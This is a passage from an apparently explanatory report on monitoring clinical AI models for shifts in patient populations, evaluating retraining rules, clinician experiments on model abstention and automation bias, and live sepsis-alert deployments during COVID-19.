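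The monitor's alarm can be useful even though the model was working as well as before. Kore and colleagues write that if a hospital has prompt and perfect outcome data and accuracy has not changed, detecting the shift adds to understanding but is not required for safety. Hospitals seldom have such data, however. If outcomes take weeks to confirm, a change in the inputs is a reason to check accuracy sooner.

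Measured accuracy can also stay stable while true accuracy falls, if the sample no longer represents the patients. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women every month because 90% of its patients are men. The model is wrong about 7 of the men and 2 of the women, an error rate of 9%. If the hospital's patients become 90% women but the sample stays the same, the hospital will still measure a 9% error rate, although the true rate, recalculated from those counts, is now about 19%. Input monitoring would reveal the mismatch between the sample and the patients.

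The stable average in the researchers' own replay shows that the model still recognised the original 14 findings, but it does not measure how well the model dealt with COVID-19. The correct answers came from software that searched the radiologists' reports for those findings, and COVID-19 was not one of them, so a model that labelled a COVID-19 patient's X-ray as pneumonia could count as correct. Averaging over 14 findings also hid changes in individual ones. When the researchers altered the mix of hospital sites, the averages changed by less than 3%, while scores for single findings were more sensitive.

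Calibration can also worsen without changing the area under the curve, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Suppose every patient's odds of sepsis double. The ranking stays the same, but patients with a predicted risk of 10% now have a true risk of 18%. If the hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk of 15% or higher, these patients will go untreated. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which ranking stayed stable while calibration worsened.

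The table gives the usual effect of four simple changes.

| Change | Input monitor | Area under the curve | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| More patients of a type the model handles well | May signal | Steady | Steady |
| A known disease becomes twice as common | May signal | Steady | Risks too low |
| Every patient's risk rises but the readings do not change | Silent | Steady | Risks too low |
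| A new disease that the outcome labels omit | May signal | Steady | Unknown for the new disease |

The first change needs no response, and the other three could harm patients. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a 2026 study of chest X-ray monitoring, therefore examines which kind of change has occurred when the signals disagree, and what action that justifies. On this evidence, a shift in the inputs justifies checking accuracy and calibration on a new sample of current patients, but not switching the model off. A steady area under the curve is a poor reason to ignore the shift.

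### How many patients a monitor needs

Kore and colleagues also created artificial changes by adding patients of one type. With 4,000 X-rays in each group, the monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it needed a 30% increase. The researchers could not fully explain the difference. They call it a hint of inequity because a hospital might get a warning about one group of patients much sooner than about another.

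Smaller samples made detection much harder. When the researchers added men, the monitor with 4,000 X-rays signalled only after a 40% increase, and with 500 it did not signal at all. The COVID-19 replay compared 500 X-rays from each of two 30-day periods, with a 30-day gap between them, so some delay was inevitable. Fewer patients came for X-rays early in the pandemic, so the researchers had to lengthen the periods to collect enough. A live monitor would also have taken longer to produce a result, at the time the hospital most needed one.

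A replay from the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm measured the effect of sample size more directly. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) present rules for monitoring and updating medical AI, which they tested partly on intensive-care records from two hospitals. Their drift score is the share of 34 monitored features whose distribution has changed significantly after a Bonferroni correction, and a score of 0.30 or more counts as minor drift. They repeatedly drew batches of patients from the second hospital and compared them with patients from the first.

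| Patients in a batch | Average drift score | Share of batches that reached 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 100% |

None of the 100 same-hospital batches at each size set off a false alarm. If those batches were independent, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3%.

The difference between the hospitals is the same in every row, but the score rises more than tenfold because larger samples make small differences statistically significant. A fixed threshold of 0.30 therefore corresponds to a different size of difference at each sample size. At 100 patients, the scores from the two hospitals hardly overlapped, so a lower threshold would have worked. Afdideh and colleagues suggest either lowering the threshold for small batches or adding up the evidence from several batches, as a CUSUM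 does.

The invented hospital, with 80 admissions a day, would reach 500 patients in about six days. That is fairly quick, but every patient in this test came from the other hospital. A new disease affecting one admission in twenty would change the distributions far less.

### Retraining after a shift

A monitor can detect a change in patients without using their outcomes, but retraining the model requires data on which of the new patients died or had sepsis. Subasri and colleagues tested two forms of retraining.

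In transfer learning, a model trained on many hospitals' records is trained further on records from the hospital that will use it. The researchers adjusted only the network's last layer and kept the rest fixed. Training on all seven hospitals improved the area under the curve by about 0.04 for both academic and community hospitals. Community hospitals gained 0.05 from a model trained on community hospitals alone, but the difference between the two gains is too small to matter given the error margins. Adding more community patients consistently made the model worse at academic hospitals, and one academic hospital got its best results when the researchers left out another's records.

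In continual learning, the model keeps updating while in use. Updates triggered by a detected shift worked better than updates at fixed intervals. The best version used the previous 60 days of patients, which allowed for delays in obtaining outcomes, and tested for shifts with 1,000 hospital stays. The seven hospitals together had about 37 new patients a day, so they would need almost four weeks to collect that many stays. One average hospital would need about six months, or somewhat less if readmissions count separately. The researchers appear to have chosen these settings on the same replay that they used to report the benefit, which would make the benefit look larger than it is.

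The article reports that during the pandemic the updated model's area under the curve was 0.44 higher than the frozen model's. This is hard to believe. The maximum is 1, so the frozen model would have had to score 0.56 or less, at best barely better than guessing, yet it had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main diagnosis groups. The article does not explain the 0.44 figure. Updating may well have helped, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

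Retraining can also make a model worse for patients it used to handle well. Guan and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting and warn that rare conditions and small groups of patients are at risk. Subasri and colleagues saw it when they trained their model for longer at each update. A hospital therefore needs a way to decide whether a retrained version should replace the one in use.

AEGIS makes that decision by testing each new version on a fixed set of past patients that it never uses for training. In the sepsis test, it gave one of four verdicts:

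- Reject, if sensitivity is below 65%.
- Clinical review, if sensitivity is only just above that floor, if it has fallen more than 1.5 percentage points below the first approved version, or if specificity is below 60%.
- Conditional approval, with closer monitoring, if the new patients show minor drift or there are concerns about matters such as fairness.
- Approve, if the version passes every check.

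A separate alarm goes off if the sensitivity of the version already in use falls below 65% on the newest patients, if it falls too far below that version's result on the fixed set, or if more than 90% of the monitored features have shifted. The first two conditions need confirmed outcomes. The third did not occur even when every patient came from the other hospital, so only an extreme change would trigger it.

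The separation is sensible because a good replacement does not make the old version safe. The worst case is an alarm combined with a rejected update, because the version in use may be failing and no replacement is ready.

Afdideh and colleagues tested these rules on 20,336 patients from the first hospital, using a conventional model over 11 rounds of assessment. The first version had a sensitivity of 72.3% and a specificity of 93.3%. The next five rounds used ordinary patients from the same hospital, and all ended in approval. The researchers designed the last five rounds to produce particular verdicts.

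| New batch | Sensitivity | Specificity | Verdict on new version | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the patients from the second hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | Conditional approval | No |
| 3,000 ordinary patients | 70.2% | 95.0% | Clinical review | No |
| 100 patients with greatly inflated values | 69.7% | 95.6% | Approve | Yes |
| 3,000 ordinary patients | 82.4% | 85.6% | Approve | No |
| 25,000 records with false labels and noise | 42.8% | 99.9% | Reject | Yes |

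The system's approval in the third row does not fit the rules. The new version's sensitivity of 69.7% is 2.6 points below the first version's and lower than the result that had just led to clinical review. The paper mentions a "gold-standard deferral" connected with the alarm and states that, without the alarm channel, this version would have gone to review. An alarm about the old version seems to have helped the new one pass, which undermines the claim that the two decisions are independent.

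The version in the fourth row caught more sepsis than the first version, but it would raise false alarms for 14.4% of patients without sepsis, up from 6.7%. It passed because the rules compare only its sensitivity with the first version's and require a specificity of just 60%. The paper describes all its thresholds as illustrative, but a hospital that adopted them unchanged could approve an update that doubled its nurses' false alarms.

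The second test case used real differences between patients. A network outlined brain tumours on MRI scans, first from patients who had been treated and later from patients awaiting surgery. Overlap between the network's outline and an expert's was scored from 0 to 1. As the training data included more scans from before surgery, overlap on such scans rose from 0.84 to 0.93. On the fixed test set, which contained only treated patients, it peaked at 0.742, then fell to 0.698. AEGIS rejected the last five versions because of this decline.

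Those rejections protected treated patients but also kept a better model from new patients. All five versions would have passed if the rules had tolerated a drop of 0.019. With 200 patients in the test set, the standard error of each average is about 0.022, so the first of the five rejections could easily have been due to chance.

The alarm missed the main change in patients. The sizes of the training sets imply that scans from before surgery first arrived in the sixth round. Overlap on the incoming scans then rose from 0.735 to 0.836, presumably because these tumours were easier to outline. In this test, the alarm went off only if overlap fell, so the rise did not trigger it. It had already gone off twice while all the scans still came from treated patients. An accuracy monitor can miss a new group of patients if they are easy cases, and the hospital may then retrain on them without realising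 that its patients have changed.

### Monitoring bought products across hospitals

A hospital that buys a finished product usually cannot retrain it, and may have too few patients to detect a change on its own. Federated monitoring is meant to overcome the shortage of patients by having each hospital process its own data and share only summaries. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried this at two sites in the UK's National Health Service. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

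The FAMOS study ran old chest X-rays, 898 at one site and 564 at the other, through two commercial products that list abnormalities. The images and patient details stayed at each site, and only aggregated results went to a central dashboard. Nobody inserted a change, and the suppliers did not update their products during the study, so there were no known changes for FAMOS to detect. The study therefore cannot give a detection rate or a detection delay.

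At the first site, the system marked 78 X-rays (8.7%) as unusual. Most of those that staff classified showed an implant or had a quality problem, such as a badly positioned patient. These marks resemble low-confidence flags, but their rate doesn't show how unusual the site's X-rays were. The researchers set the threshold using the same X-rays, at a level about a tenth of them would exceed, so the system would have marked nearly a tenth of any collection. To detect a rise in unusual X-rays, a hospital would have to set the threshold using X-rays from an earlier, stable period.

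FAMOS also kept a CUSUM chart for each abnormality, adjusted for age and sex, to see whether a product had started to report it more or less often. Four charts signalled a change, including one for masses in the middle of the chest. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 80 charts would produce four false alarms on average if nothing had changed. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the signals may be due to chance.

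The comparable data from the second site no longer existed because the platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days and the researchers tried to extract them too late. Only summaries had left the site, so there was apparently no central copy to analyse. A hospital that needs evidence about a slow change, or about an incident discovered months later, has to keep the raw data much longer.

The third part of the study followed eight staff members who accepted or rejected the products' findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement did not rise at the first site, but at the second the fitted trend rose from about 70% to 83%. The staff may have stopped checking carefully, or they may have learned that the product was usually right. The study did not record the correct answers, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

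### What a replay leaves out

The doctors in the Toronto records never saw the model's predictions, so a replay estimates how accurate the model would be if nobody acted on its scores. It leaves out any treatment the scores would prompt. A replay also can't show whether anyone would read a monitor's signal, believe it and find its cause. The FAMOS readers responded to real products, but no patient's care depended on their answers.

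Stored records can also give a model information that it would not have on a ward. Subasri and colleagues filled gaps with a patient's earlier values and, where there were none, with later ones. If any of those later values were recorded after the prediction was due, the model was using future data. The AEGIS sepsis test did use future data, as the paper acknowledges, because it summarised each patient's entire stay in intensive care. One of the most influential inputs was the length of that stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves.

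The researchers in these studies simulated changes that were easy to specify, such as more men, noisier measurements or patients from another site. A monitor that detects all of these may still miss a new documentation template that affects one ward, or a new disease that looks like an old one. COVID-19 is a fairer test because nobody designed it, but the researchers knew when it had arrived and could choose their methods and time windows accordingly, while a hospital using a live monitor in early 2020 would not have known there was a change to detect.

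## Experiments with clinicians: what people do when the system withholds an answer

A replay can show which outputs a system would have withheld, but not how clinicians would have decided without them. Researchers often assume that a clinician who learns that the system has abstained decides exactly as she would with no system, and the formal deferral rule depends on the same assumption. Experiments with clinicians can test that assumption.

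### Following a wrong answer

The main reason to withhold a doubtful output is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when it is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how much harm this can do. The study gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. Without AI, 73.0% of their diagnoses were correct. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (95% interval 7.2 to 15.5).

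Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the model's predictions. Some of these should have revealed that the model was biased, because they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. That was 2.3 points better than with the biased model without explanations, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

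Clinicians in other specialties differ in how readily they follow a system. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, participants were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not, though part of that gap may have arisen because the cases the AI got wrong were harder. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI led junior doctors to correct a wrong reading in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%.

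*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists followed correct AI advice in only 10% of the cases where it could have corrected their error (139 of 1,384). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own decision 86% of the time (487 of 569). Withholding wrong outputs from clinicians like these would help little, because most of them ignore the outputs anyway.

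### The message "the model defers to you"

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether withholding wrong outputs would protect clinicians' decisions in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026). They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, nearly all of whom practised hospital medicine. The 45 cases came from real patients with acute respiratory failure at one academic hospital. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to determine whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure, COPD or any combination of the three. The standard treatment is antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

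Each clinician treated nine of these patients in an online survey that took about 20 minutes. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's scores and 134 to see a version that sometimes abstained. In three of the six cases, the model's score was badly wrong for at least one condition. The abstention group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of that score, next to the scores for the other conditions. Before these cases, they had to confirm that the message could appear whether or not the model had predicted the condition.

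The table covers only decisions where the model was wrong or, in a few cases, where the researchers withheld a correct score to imitate an imperfect detector. It shows missed treatments as a share of the conditions that were present and unnecessary treatments as a share of those that were absent, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Clinician alone | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
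| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Missed treatments | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

Withholding the score removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed ones. When the model is wrong about a condition that a patient has, it shows a low score. Clinicians who saw that low score missed 41% of the treatments, and those who saw the deferral message instead missed 42%. The second group acted as if "the model defers to you" meant that the condition was unlikely.

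Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the diagnosis was absent, despite having confirmed that it did not mean this. Or the displayed scores may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. If a screen shows a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily. The survey form asked for a separate judgement on each of the three conditions, so nobody could forget the withheld one. The effect could be larger on a ward, where no form asks about pneumonia.

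The clinicians still benefited from the scores the system did show. On conditions where the model was mostly right, they made 76% of treatment decisions correctly without the model, 81% when they saw all its scores and 83% with the version that abstained.

### How firm the result is

The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was. One reason is that accuracy covers both patients who need a treatment and those who do not. If half the withheld conditions were present, an 11-point rise in missed treatments and a 1-point rise in unnecessary ones would lower accuracy by only 6 points. Jabbour and colleagues sized the study to detect a 10-point change, so a smaller change could be real and still not reach significance. The result therefore does not show that accuracy returned to its original level.

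The wide intervals in the table are a poor guide to statistical significance because they include variation between patients, much of which cancels out when the analysis compares decisions on the same patients. The intervals for 62% and 50% overlap heavily, but the difference has a p-value below 0.001.

The evidence on missed treatments is weaker. The p-value is between 0.01 and 0.05, and the researchers made six such comparisons for treatment decisions, two for each row of the table. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.008, which this result does not meet. Treatment was also not the main outcome they had registered in advance. That outcome, diagnostic accuracy, was 63% when clinicians worked alone, 53% when they saw wrong scores and 62% when those scores were withheld, so withholding the scores restored almost all of the lost accuracy.

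Clinicians who saw the deferral message also leaned towards "no" in their diagnoses. They missed more conditions than clinicians working alone (46% against 39%) and wrongly diagnosed fewer (21% against 28%), so overall accuracy was nearly the same. Neither difference is marked as significant, but together they make it more likely that the rise in missed treatments is real.

The order of the cases is also a problem. Everyone worked alone on the first three patients and with AI on the last six, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference. Only the comparison between the two AI groups was randomised. It supports the finding that withholding reduced unnecessary treatments, but the finding that missed treatments increased depends on the comparison with the earlier cases.

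Unlike clinicians on a ward, those in the survey could not examine the patient or order a test, and their mistakes harmed no one. They also had only brief instructions on what a deferral meant, and Jabbour and colleagues suggest that more training might prevent the missed treatments.

The choice of what to withhold was also unrealistically good. The researchers used the known diagnoses to select 28 of the model's 135 predictions, nearly all of them wrong, and withheld those. A live system could not do this because the diagnoses would not yet be known. The experiment therefore measures how clinicians respond to deferral when it is almost always justified.

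The comparisons between groups of clinicians are exploratory, and the researchers did not test the differences for significance. Accuracy among nurse practitioners and physician assistants fell from 66% to 48% when the model showed wrong scores and recovered to 61% when it withheld them. Physicians' accuracy fell from 62% to 52% and recovered only to 54%. Missed treatments rose by 10 or 11 percentage points in both groups when the model deferred.

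Prior experience with such tools seemed to matter more. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had not used them and by 2 points among those who had. But the question covered any "clinical decision support tool", which need not involve AI, and the experienced clinicians were older and more often male and physicians. They had also missed more treatments to begin with, 35% against 30% for the inexperienced clinicians. A hospital should not assume from this that experienced staff are safe from the problem.

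### Withholding the whole answer

An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that a model had deferred to humans because its confidence was too low. The researchers varied whether people saw a message that the model had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. They selected the photographs so that exactly half the predictions were right.

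The table shows how often people were correct. The figures for photographs with a prediction are calculated from published averages.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral message | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral message | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they were told that the model had deferred but were not shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues think, but did not test, that the message may have led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. Without a deferral message, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while a correct one raised it by only 5.1. Photographs that were hard for people tended to be hard for the model too, so people were more open to influence on the photographs where the model was wrong.

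The message may have worked better here because there was only one question and the system withheld the whole answer, so there were no other predictions to draw attention away. The participants were also amateurs on a task where guessing is right half the time, which left plenty of room for extra effort to help. The main results are overall accuracy, which would not reveal an increase in missed animals if people also raised fewer false alarms. Bondi and colleagues expect the results to differ with other data, other uses and more expert participants.

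### Confidence levels and explanations

A system can display a doubtful output with a confidence level instead of withholding it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people were less confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was low, averaging about 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.9 when it was high. People evidently noticed the difference in certainty, but a quarter-point drop is small, and lower confidence does not necessarily lead to a better decision. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on confidence.

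Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy on a difficult task rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation, their confidence increased but accuracy was 48.8%. The available descriptions of the two experiments do not identify the participants as clinicians, so the results are weak evidence of how clinicians would behave on a ward.

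A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports that 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* found that AI made dental readers more confident in both correct and incorrect assessments. Among students and general dentists, confidence became a less reliable sign of whether they were right, while specialist radiologists' confidence still differed more clearly between correct and incorrect assessments.

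A hospital therefore can't rely on clinicians' sense of certainty to catch errors in the output it displays. A percentage or a highlighted image may be useful for other reasons, but these results provide no evidence that adding either makes a doubtful score safe to show.

### How often advice appears

Assessing each alert takes effort, and clinicians who receive too many may stop assessing them. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues as evidence that receiving many recommendations leads clinicians to accept a substantially smaller share of them. It also cites a field study of radiologists in which two of three departments stopped using AI findings altogether because assessing them took so much effort.

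Their own experiment tested whether giving advice less often would help. They asked 455 people recruited online to make eight personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice every time. The other group saw "No advice available" instead of advice on two randomly chosen decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

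| | Advice every time | Advice withheld twice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves most expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Participants in the top 30% for self-rated expertise accepted more advice after a system had sometimes withheld it. Everyone else accepted less, but that difference could be due to chance. All the advice was sound, so participants were not reacting to mistakes.

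The experts' response over time resembles alert fatigue. On questions they had first answered wrongly, experts who always received advice accepted 56.7% of it early in the experiment and 41.4% later, though this decline was not significant (p = 0.082). Among experts whose system sometimes abstained, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. The later gap of about 26 points between the groups was significant.

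Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort, which the experts rated about 20% lower when the system sometimes abstained. But in their own analysis, lower effort accounts for only about 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points of extra acceptance. Another possible cause is that the group with constant advice received two recommendations to choose a particular good option even if they had already chosen another good one. Such advice is correct but of little use, and may have irritated people who thought they knew the subject. The researchers found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance, but with 115 experts across both groups, they could have missed one.

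The experiment modestly supports giving wards fewer, more selective alerts, but it does not measure how clinicians respond to frequent low-confidence flags. The system in the experiment abstained on a quarter of decisions, while the invented hospital's system flags 5% of patients. If five in six of those flags fall on patients whom the model would have scored accurately, staff may learn to ignore the flags, as they do with false alerts.

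### Deferral as a safety mechanism

Clinicians have reason to want a system that can abstain. A radiologist in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". Jabbour and colleagues quote a 2026 article by Azad, Krumholz and Saria that calls deferral a "first-class safety mechanism", but they object that deferral is not neutral, because it changed which errors clinicians made.

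How much withholding wrong scores protects patients depends on the relative harm of missed and unnecessary treatments. If the two are equally harmful, the total harm across 100 decisions like those in the experiment, with the condition present in half, is 36 units for clinicians alone, 48 when wrong scores are shown and 42 when they are withheld. Withholding then removes about half of the added harm. If a missed treatment is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary one, the totals are 175, 233 and 231, and withholding removes almost none of it. Jabbour and colleagues think missed treatments may be the worse error in acute respiratory failure, because delayed antibiotics can harm patients with severe infections.

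Withholding a wrong score was not meaningfully worse than showing it, and it prevented many unnecessary treatments. But real detectors also withhold correct scores, which is a harder problem. In the 259-clinician experiment, withholding a wrong score raised treatment accuracy by about 5 points, from 50% to 55%. Withholding a correct one would lower it by about 5 points, from 81% to 76%, if clinicians then did as well as they did alone. Withholding therefore helps only if at least half the withheld scores are wrong. The corresponding share is 40% for diagnoses, and 37% for the Serengeti photographs when no deferral message appears. These are rough estimates that count every error equally, but they are fairly close.

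Many detectors would fall short of this. In the earlier example, only 10% of the flags from a detector with an AUC of 0.90 were for unfamiliar patients, and the model might be right about some of those patients. A hospital that withheld every flagged score would probably lose more correct decisions than it gained. It could instead withhold scores only when an error is likely, such as when a laboratory value is impossible, and show the other flagged scores with a caution. This approach follows from the arithmetic, but these experiments did not test it.

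Deferral is therefore useful alongside other safeguards but is a poor choice as the main one. A hospital that uses it should count how often flagged patients miss treatment they need, because overall accuracy can hide these cases.

### Wording for a flag

The experiments give some guidance on what a flag should display when the system withholds a score. For a sepsis model, the message could read:

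"The sepsis score has been withheld. The model has not assessed this patient for sepsis. This message does not mean that sepsis is less likely. Please assess the patient as you would without the model."

| Part of the message | Reason for including it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| No score on display | Amateurs did better without the uncertain prediction; clinicians gave fewer unnecessary treatments | Whether this holds when most withheld scores are correct |
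| A plain statement that the system withheld it | It raised accuracy on the Serengeti photographs | Whether it does so for clinicians |
| The name of the condition, and that it is no less likely | Clinicians missed more treatments after "the model defers to you" | Whether the statement reduces missed treatments |
| A request to assess the patient independently | It gives staff a task instead of an unexplained gap | Whether busy staff act on it |

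The third part is the most important change from the message Jabbour and colleagues used. Their clinicians had confirmed at the start that a deferral was not a negative result, but they still missed more treatments. Repeating the point on every flag is reasonable, but it may be just as ineffective. It could also cause the opposite error if staff read "sepsis" on the screen as a weak alert and order antibiotics without other grounds.

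A system that covers several conditions could hide every score when it abstains on one. This would stop the remaining scores from drawing attention away from the withheld condition, but would also remove predictions that helped clinicians. Neither Jabbour and colleagues nor Bondi and colleagues tested this option. They also did not test messages that give the reason for abstention, such as a missing blood count, or messages that ask for a specific test. Unlike "the model defers to you", such messages would give staff something to correct. But the experiments on explanations suggest that information that seems helpful may not improve decisions.

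A hospital could compare two wordings on written cases before using either on patients. It would need about 300 decisions per wording, on cases where the patient has the condition, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed treatments from 42% back to 31%. That figure assumes the decisions are independent, so the hospital would need more if each clinician judged several cases. The test should also include patients without the condition, because otherwise a wording that led staff to treat everyone would look like a success.

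## Live deployments: two sepsis systems and a changed laboratory test

Many US hospitals were already running the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model when COVID-19 reached them in early 2020. Their records of its alerts give a rare view of a live system whose patients changed within a few weeks.

### The Epic model in the spring of 2020

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* covers four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, from November 2019 to April 2020. The researchers counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, with at most one per patient per day. They aligned each hospital's data to the week of its first COVID-19 case.

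| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert rose at most of the larger hospitals, but the change varied among the smaller ones.

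The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. Karandeep Singh, who headed the university's clinical AI committee, said the alerts had reached "levels that felt untenable" (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

A control chart of the percentage of patients with alerts could probably have given the committee some warning. The average hospital in the study had about 420 patients before the pandemic, and 9.0% of them had an alert on a given day. Two weeks after the first case, it had 286 patients. At the earlier rate there would have been 26 alerts a day, but there were 43. That is 3.6 standard deviations above the expected number, enough to cross the usual limit about a week before Michigan acted. A chart of the number of alerts would have crossed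 its limit a week later, because the fall in patient numbers partly offset the rise in the alert rate. These calculations are for an average hospital. They treat each day's patients as new, which makes the warning look clearer than it would have been.

### Sicker patients or a failing model

The committee could not have learned from either chart why the alerts were rising. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. If none of these absent patients would have had an alert, the original 953 alerts would have amounted to 14% of the 6,634 patients who remained. The actual share was 21%, so about 410 alerts a day need another explanation.

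The new patients may have been sicker. The researchers cite a study in which more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave went to intensive care or died. Alternatively, the model may have mistaken COVID-19 for the bacterial sepsis in its training records. In an invented example, both explanations produce the same number of alerts but affect staff differently. The example assumes 1,000 patients and a model that initially catches half of the sepsis cases.

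| | Before | Sicker patients, same model | Same patients, worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 316 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 25 | 158 | 25 |
| False alarms | 65 | 47 | 180 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 28% | 77% | 12% |

The alerts become much more trustworthy in one case and nearly worthless in the other. What happened in 2020 was probably a mixture of the two, but the study did not measure accuracy, so the proportions can't be determined from its results.

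A hospital could find out which explanation is right with fairly little work by having doctors review the records of 50 patients with alerts. They would expect to confirm sepsis in about 38 of them under the first explanation and in six under the second. Even a rough review would distinguish between the two, though identifying a mixture of both would require reviewing more patients.

The researchers point out that hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts for bacterial infection, so even an accurate alert might have prompted unsuitable care for a patient whose organs were failing because of a virus. Pausing the alerts was therefore defensible even if the model was working well. It may also have done patients little harm, since the researchers note that sepsis warning systems had not reliably improved outcomes at that time. But nobody compared patients' outcomes with and without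 the alerts during those weeks.

All of these were alerts, not low-confidence flags. The developers of COMPOSER wrote in 2021 that no existing sepsis model had a built-in way to detect unfamiliar patients. If flags had jumped at the same time, that would have been evidence that the new patients differed from the old ones, but a steady flag rate would not have shown whether they did.

### The updated Epic model

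The second version of the model performed clearly better than the first at four health systems in Wong and colleagues' 2026 validation. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. With each site's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients who crossed it had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

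The comparison is slightly biased towards the new version, which was live while the old one ran silently. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and a live alert can prompt both. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed since the switch, so a large distortion is unlikely.

The workload is still heavy, because staff would have to examine 21 to 35 high scores to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. They would have to examine four to eight to find one who develops sepsis at any time during the stay. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

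The model did worst at the two specialist centres, where more patients developed sepsis after admission, and better at the sites where most cases began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues think sepsis acquired in hospital is harder to predict. If so, the model could become less accurate at a hospital that starts taking more complex patients, even with no fault in the data or software.

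The study provides little evidence about sudden change, because it covers periods between August 2023 and March 2025, when nothing like the spring of 2020 happened. According to Epic, more than 100 health organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

### How COMPOSER decides not to score a patient

The developers of COMPOSER, the system at UC San Diego Health, tried to build the missing check into the model. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* describes three parts that work in sequence.

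The first part allows for old measurements. It multiplies each vital sign and laboratory result by a weight that depends on the hours since staff last measured it:

weight = 2 × (1 − 1/(1 + e^(−α² × hours/24)))

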